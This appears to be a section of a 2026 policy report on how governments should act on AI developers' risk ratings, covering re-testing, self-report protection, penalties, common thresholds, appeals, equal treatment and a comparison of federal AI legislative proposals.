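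### Independent re-testing before a designation

A company's high risk rating can be a good reason for officials to examine a model, but a separate team should test the model before officials restrict it. This testing matters most when the rating is precautionary.

The company described earlier gives a high rating to any model with a one-in-five chance of having a dangerous ability. Suppose a re-test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 such high-rated models, 20 have the ability. The re-test flags 16 of those, along with 4 of the 80 that don't have it. If officials restricted every high-rated model, they would be right one time in five. If they restricted only the 20 flagged models, they would be right four times in five but would miss four dangerous ones. Officials therefore have good reason to hold off on a designation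 when a re-test is clean, but the company should not remove its safeguards on that basis, because the model could be one of the four that the re-test missed.

The AI Security Institute's work on Mythos shows that a government team can run demanding hacking tests on a developer's best model. The United States has some of the same capacity. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI already evaluates models before release under agreements with the major developers, and has examined what they can do with their safeguards removed. He thinks the United States still needs a published standard that links particular findings to particular restrictions. Re-testing ranks second because nobody has compared designations made after a re-test with those made without one.

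SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the June executive order gave the job of testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), while OpenAI preferred the civilian scientists at CAISI. The NSA knows more about real attacks, but outsiders can't check a classified result, so a company that wanted to dispute a designation would do better with a civilian test whose results it could read.

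A dangerous model could do harm while officials wait for re-test results. In an emergency, they could impose a short temporary order immediately and re-test the model while the order is in force, before imposing a longer restriction. Anthropic's framework allows for something like this, with provisional measures against imminent catastrophic risks that end after a set period unless a court upholds them.

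Staffing is harder to solve. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security + Technology notes in its commentary that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. The same would be true of a re-testing rule. With too few testers, officials would have to either restrict models they had not tested or leave dangerous ones unrestricted.

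### Limited protection for honest self-reports

A developer that reports a dangerous ability gives its opponents evidence. California's complaint against OpenAI already relies on what the company knew. One version of Anthropic's framework would make this problem worse. An agency could seek fines if the developer's risk assessment or an outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. To prevent overreach, the framework also includes an optional rule barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If legislators adopted both, a company that frankly reported such a risk would give the agency grounds to act, while a company that found no such risk would be safe from these fines unless the outside evaluator disagreed.

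US courts already have a rule for a similar problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a measure taken afterwards that would have made the injury less likely. If a landlord repairs a stair after a tenant falls, for example, the tenant can't use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent. But if the landlord claims that the stair couldn't have been repaired, the tenant can use the repair to show that it could. The rule exists mainly so that people won't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit.

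A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly raises a model's risk rating or reports a dangerous ability. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could not use the report itself to prove fault. They could still use the underlying test results, and could use the report against a company that later denied knowing about the danger. Officials could still restrict the model. The company would lose the protection if it reported only after a journalist or regulator found the problem, or if it left out results it already had.

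Legislators would have to write this as a new rule, because Rule 407 protects repairs made after an injury, and a rating usually comes before one. Federal courts have also often declined to extend Rule 407 to the investigation that led to the repair, the part most like a risk rating.

The best evidence for protecting reports is the EPA's amnesty, which capped penalties and brought in thousands of overdue chemical studies. It had no comparison group, so some of those studies might have arrived anyway. Rule 407, which bars using repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, adds little evidence. A landlord has to fix a broken stair to prevent another accident anyway, and may never have heard of the rule. AI companies' lawyers would certainly know about a similar rule for their industry, so it might influence the companies more.

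Injured people would lose a convenient piece of evidence, and they might reasonably object that the law was protecting the company best placed to prevent the harm. But without some protection, the company might never have written the report, leaving them with nothing to use. Victims would also keep access to the test results, which are usually better evidence than the company's label for them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked for broad immunity. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal law should not by itself protect a company from liability. Anthropic did ask for an exemption from public-records laws for the incident reports it sends to the government. The exemption would spare companies some embarrassment, but it would also make underreporting harder for outsiders to detect.

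### Penalties in three directions

If the law punishes only ratings that are too low, a company can protect itself by rating everything high or by testing less. Drug trial sponsors and Californian businesses both issued large numbers of needless warnings when warnings cost them almost nothing. This is fairly good evidence that companies lean towards the error with the smaller penalty, but weaker evidence that penalising needless warnings would correct them, because nobody has tried that in those industries. The case for punishing companies that test too little rests mostly on economic models.

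Each penalty needs a different test:

- **Low ratings.** Did the company give a lower rating than its own results supported?
- **Exaggeration.** Did the company announce that a model met a threshold when its records said only that it might?
- **Under-investigation.** Did the company skip a required test, or run it so badly that it could not have found the ability?

A penalty for exaggeration could deter companies from making precautionary ratings. The law can avoid this by penalizing a company only when its announcement doesn't match its records. A company would never be punished for writing "we cannot rule this out" when its experts believe that.

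Access to those records also reduces the fine needed to deter exaggeration. In the earlier payoff example, the fine had to exceed 300 because the chance of exposure was only one in ten. If an auditor who can read the internal files has a one-in-two chance of exposing the company, a fine just above 60 is enough. Good audits therefore allow smaller fines, which are less likely to bankrupt a company that made an honest mistake.

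Anthropic's framework would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations, which could include exaggeration. It would also let an agency seek fines from companies that failed to run those evaluations, and the fines would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, is stricter about testing. It would bar a developer from deploying an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer that stayed out for a year would owe at least $365 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a violation.

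Letting the outside auditor add a few tests each year would help fill the gaps in any required list, since the company couldn't know in advance which added tests to prepare for. The extra tests would take time and money, and biological laboratory trials would take far more of both than hacking tests.

### Common thresholds

If all developers used the same thresholds, no company could change its threshold just before releasing a model, and officials could compare ratings from different companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. A company could still adopt a stricter threshold.

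For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h):

expected harm = N × P × h

The harm that AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. Suppose criminals attempt a certain crime 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The total harm is $20 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The researchers then adjust for how the company releases the model. If restricting it to vetted customers cut the added harm to a fifth, the model would add $5 million. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold if only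 one is open to the public.

A common minimum is easier to set for some dangers than for others. Anterola and colleagues think one is feasible for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's High level describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's level. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. For automated AI research, they used the observed rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, and their proposed threshold covers the wording all three companies use.

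Even the cyber figures are very rough. The researchers take $500 billion as the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, from an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that cost by 1%, the added harm would be between $1 billion and $10 billion, so two honest companies could place the same model on opposite sides of a $5 billion threshold. The researchers describe their other inputs, such as success rates, as their own illustrative estimates.

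Evidence from other industries on common thresholds is mixed. Chemical suppliers and German banks made their ratings under government-written rules, but inspectors and economists still found many that were wrong or skewed. A common threshold stops a company from changing the definition, but the company can still misjudge whether its product meets the threshold. Common thresholds therefore rank below audits and re-testing, which check that judgement.

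A bad common threshold could also be worse than several imperfect ones, because every company would then miss the same danger. Regular revision would help, as would letting companies keep stricter thresholds of their own, since one of them might notice a danger the common scale missed. Someone would have to pay for the shared tests and keep them secret enough that developers didn't train their models to pass them.

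### Written reasons, appeal and expiry dates

A government that restricts a model should explain why in writing, let the company challenge the decision before a judge, and set a date on which the restriction ends unless officials renew it. These steps limit the damage from a mistaken designation. They may also lead companies to rate their models more honestly, because they have less to fear from a restriction that is short and open to challenge.

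In the payoff model, a designation raised the cost of a high rating from 100 to 300, so the chance of discovery had to reach 0.7 to keep the company honest. If the designation expired after a quarter of the time, its extra cost would fall from 200 to 50, bringing the total to 150, and a chance of discovery of about 0.33 would be enough. This assumes the costs build up evenly over time, which may be optimistic, since a company can lose customers permanently in the first week.

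Court review can catch a designation that officials imposed for the wrong reason. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for insisting on limits to the military use of its models.

But courts are often too slow to help. That ruling came almost six months after the Pentagon confirmed the designation, though the judge had temporarily blocked it before then. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and Legion dropped its lawsuit after they ended. For an order that short, a duty to give reasons on the first day helps more than a right of appeal. If Lutnick had been required to state the facts behind his order, Anthropic could have answered them within the week.

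If officials object that detailed reasons would teach attackers how to misuse the model or reveal government intelligence, they could give the sensitive details to the judge and the company's cleared lawyers, and publish a summary that identifies the danger and the tests. The public would still have to take some of the reasons on trust, but it would know more than it did in June.

Legislators can also make it too hard to restrict a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. A fairer test would weigh that harm against the harm from blocking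 the model.

### Treating equally capable models alike

Before restricting one company's model, officials would run the same tests on its closest rivals. They would then impose the same restriction on any model that did equally well, or explain why they had not. Anthropic's framework lists a version of this rule among its options for preventing overreach.

The rule would weaken the link between a company's honesty and its punishment. In the payoff model, a designation lowers the company's payoff by an extra 200 only if the company rates its AI model high. If officials also tested low-rated models and restricted every model with the same ability, the company would lose the 200 whatever rating it chose. The chance of discovery needed to keep it honest would then drop from 0.7 back to 0.2. The rule would fail if officials tested only high-rated models, because a company could still avoid the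 restriction by giving a low rating.

The evidence comes mostly from one case, the June order that followed the reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). By late June, Anthropic and the government were discussing a common technical framework for judging future jailbreaks. If officials had been required to apply the standard to every company from the start, they would have had to face Anthropic's objection before they issued the order.

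Hoefer describes two theories of when a government should control a model. Under the first, the government asks whether the model gives an adversary something new. Under the second, it asks only whether the model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The first theory leads to few restrictions and the second to many. He thinks the second is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. He also thinks that waiting for proof of a new ability may mean acting too late. A comparison rule is compatible with either theory, but officials would have to choose one and stick to it.

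Models with equal ability don't always warrant equal treatment, because one company may have much better safeguards or may sell only to vetted customers. Officials could take such differences into account as long as they named them and had tested them. Requiring equal treatment could well lead officials to restrict nobody, since restricting five companies is much harder politically than restricting one. But restricting only one of five models with the same ability would leave that ability available from the other four.

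### A citation rule, with a worked example

A disclosure rule would require officials who cite a rating in an order or a formal finding to state whose scale it is, how certain the company was, which safeguards the tested version had and who did the testing. Warren's and Blumenthal's letters both show how people can state a claim with more certainty as they repeat it. They don't show that the rule would prevent this, and it wouldn't apply to senators' letters. Following the rule would add a few lines to each document and take some staff time.

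Suppose an official wants to restrict OpenAI's Astra and drafts this sentence:

> OpenAI admits that Astra is a critical threat to national security.

The official should make six checks before using it:

1. **Whose scale is it?** The scale is OpenAI's own, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent level. "Critical" is therefore OpenAI's term for a defined ability, not a general description of a threat.
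2. **How certain was the company?** From 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it believed that Astra met it. An order written in August would need the weaker wording.
3. **Which safeguards were in place?** OpenAI presented results from a version with special access for defensive security work. It judged that the safeguards on the released product reduced the risk enough.
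4. **Who tested the model?** The published evidence for the rating came mainly from OpenAI. The official should ask for a re-test, both with and without the safeguards.
5. **How do comparable models perform?** If a rival's model passes the same tests, the official needs a reason to restrict only Astra.
6. **Does the rating prove what the law requires?** One of the export rules behind the June order requires an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence users. A capability rating says nothing about who will get the model, so the official needs separate evidence for that.

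After the first four checks, the sentence might read:

By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had concluded, mainly from its own tests, that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold on OpenAI's scale. It released the model after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

This version is longer and much less dramatic. It also can't justify the order by itself, and it is useful for the official to learn that before a judge reviews the order. The order would need a second sentence giving the re-test result and a third giving the evidence about foreign users. If the re-test found that the released product gave attackers little help, the official should drop the order rather than just soften its wording.

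Even if busy officials copied the four items from a template without thinking, a reader could still see that the rating was precautionary or that nobody outside the company had tested the model. Developers could help by printing a sentence with these items at the top of each system card, and an outside auditor could confirm that it was accurate.

### What the current proposals contain

Five proposals from roughly the past 15 months include some of these safeguards. One is an open letter that 20 organisations and several individuals sent to Senate leaders in September 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published it (ARI, 2026).

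| Proposal | Testing and audits | Can the government block a model? | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Federal test before release; yearly audit by a firm the developer retains; federally certified assessors | No | Common audit standards; enforceable penalties |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Yes, through a federal court | Court review; reports of imminent risk within 72 hours |
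| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Tests by agencies or licensed organisations; embedded evaluators | Yes | A defined administrative process; disclosure of serious incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in 2025 | Compulsory federal testing programme | Yes, if the developer does not take part | Daily fines for staying out |
| Civil-society letter, September 2026 | Compulsory independent audits | Not specified | Binding standards set by the government; states may go further |

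All five would make some form of outside testing or auditing compulsory. They differ most on what happens after a bad result. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Companies would have little reason to hide a dangerous ability, because a bad result would do them less harm, but the blueprint would give the government no power to stop a company from releasing a model after publishing an alarming result.

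Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the danger were foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill would have made the June order much harder to impose. Hashim thinks the draft is clearly the work of a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it.

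*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft turned the ideas in the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He also promised to revise the wording on which state laws the bill would override. The omission of random assignment and pooled funding matters because they were the parts of the June framework with the best evidence behind them.

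Amodei's plan is closer to the June framework. It would let the government block both public releases and internal uses of a model, under a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". It would also require the government to license outside testers, which would address part of the criticism of the draft bill. But a licensed tester can still depend on its client for income, so the plan would need the lottery or the common fund to provide the safeguard that worked in Gujarat.

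The civil-society letter is the firmest of the five on who should write the scale. Its signatories want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, which would probably produce common thresholds. They also want states to remain free to go further than Congress, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed such a law without requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, a company's self-rating would lose most of the legal force it now has in California.

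OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards stronger rules on auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced the company's support for two California bills that had passed the legislature. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. The Illinois audit law, which OpenAI also supported, still lets developers hire their own auditors.

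Safeguards that protect companies from being penalized for reporting risks honestly get the least attention. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the civil-society letter protects prompt self-reports, sets rules for how officials cite ratings, or requires equally capable models to be treated alike. Anthropic did suggest equal treatment in June, the same month the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models but only asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.
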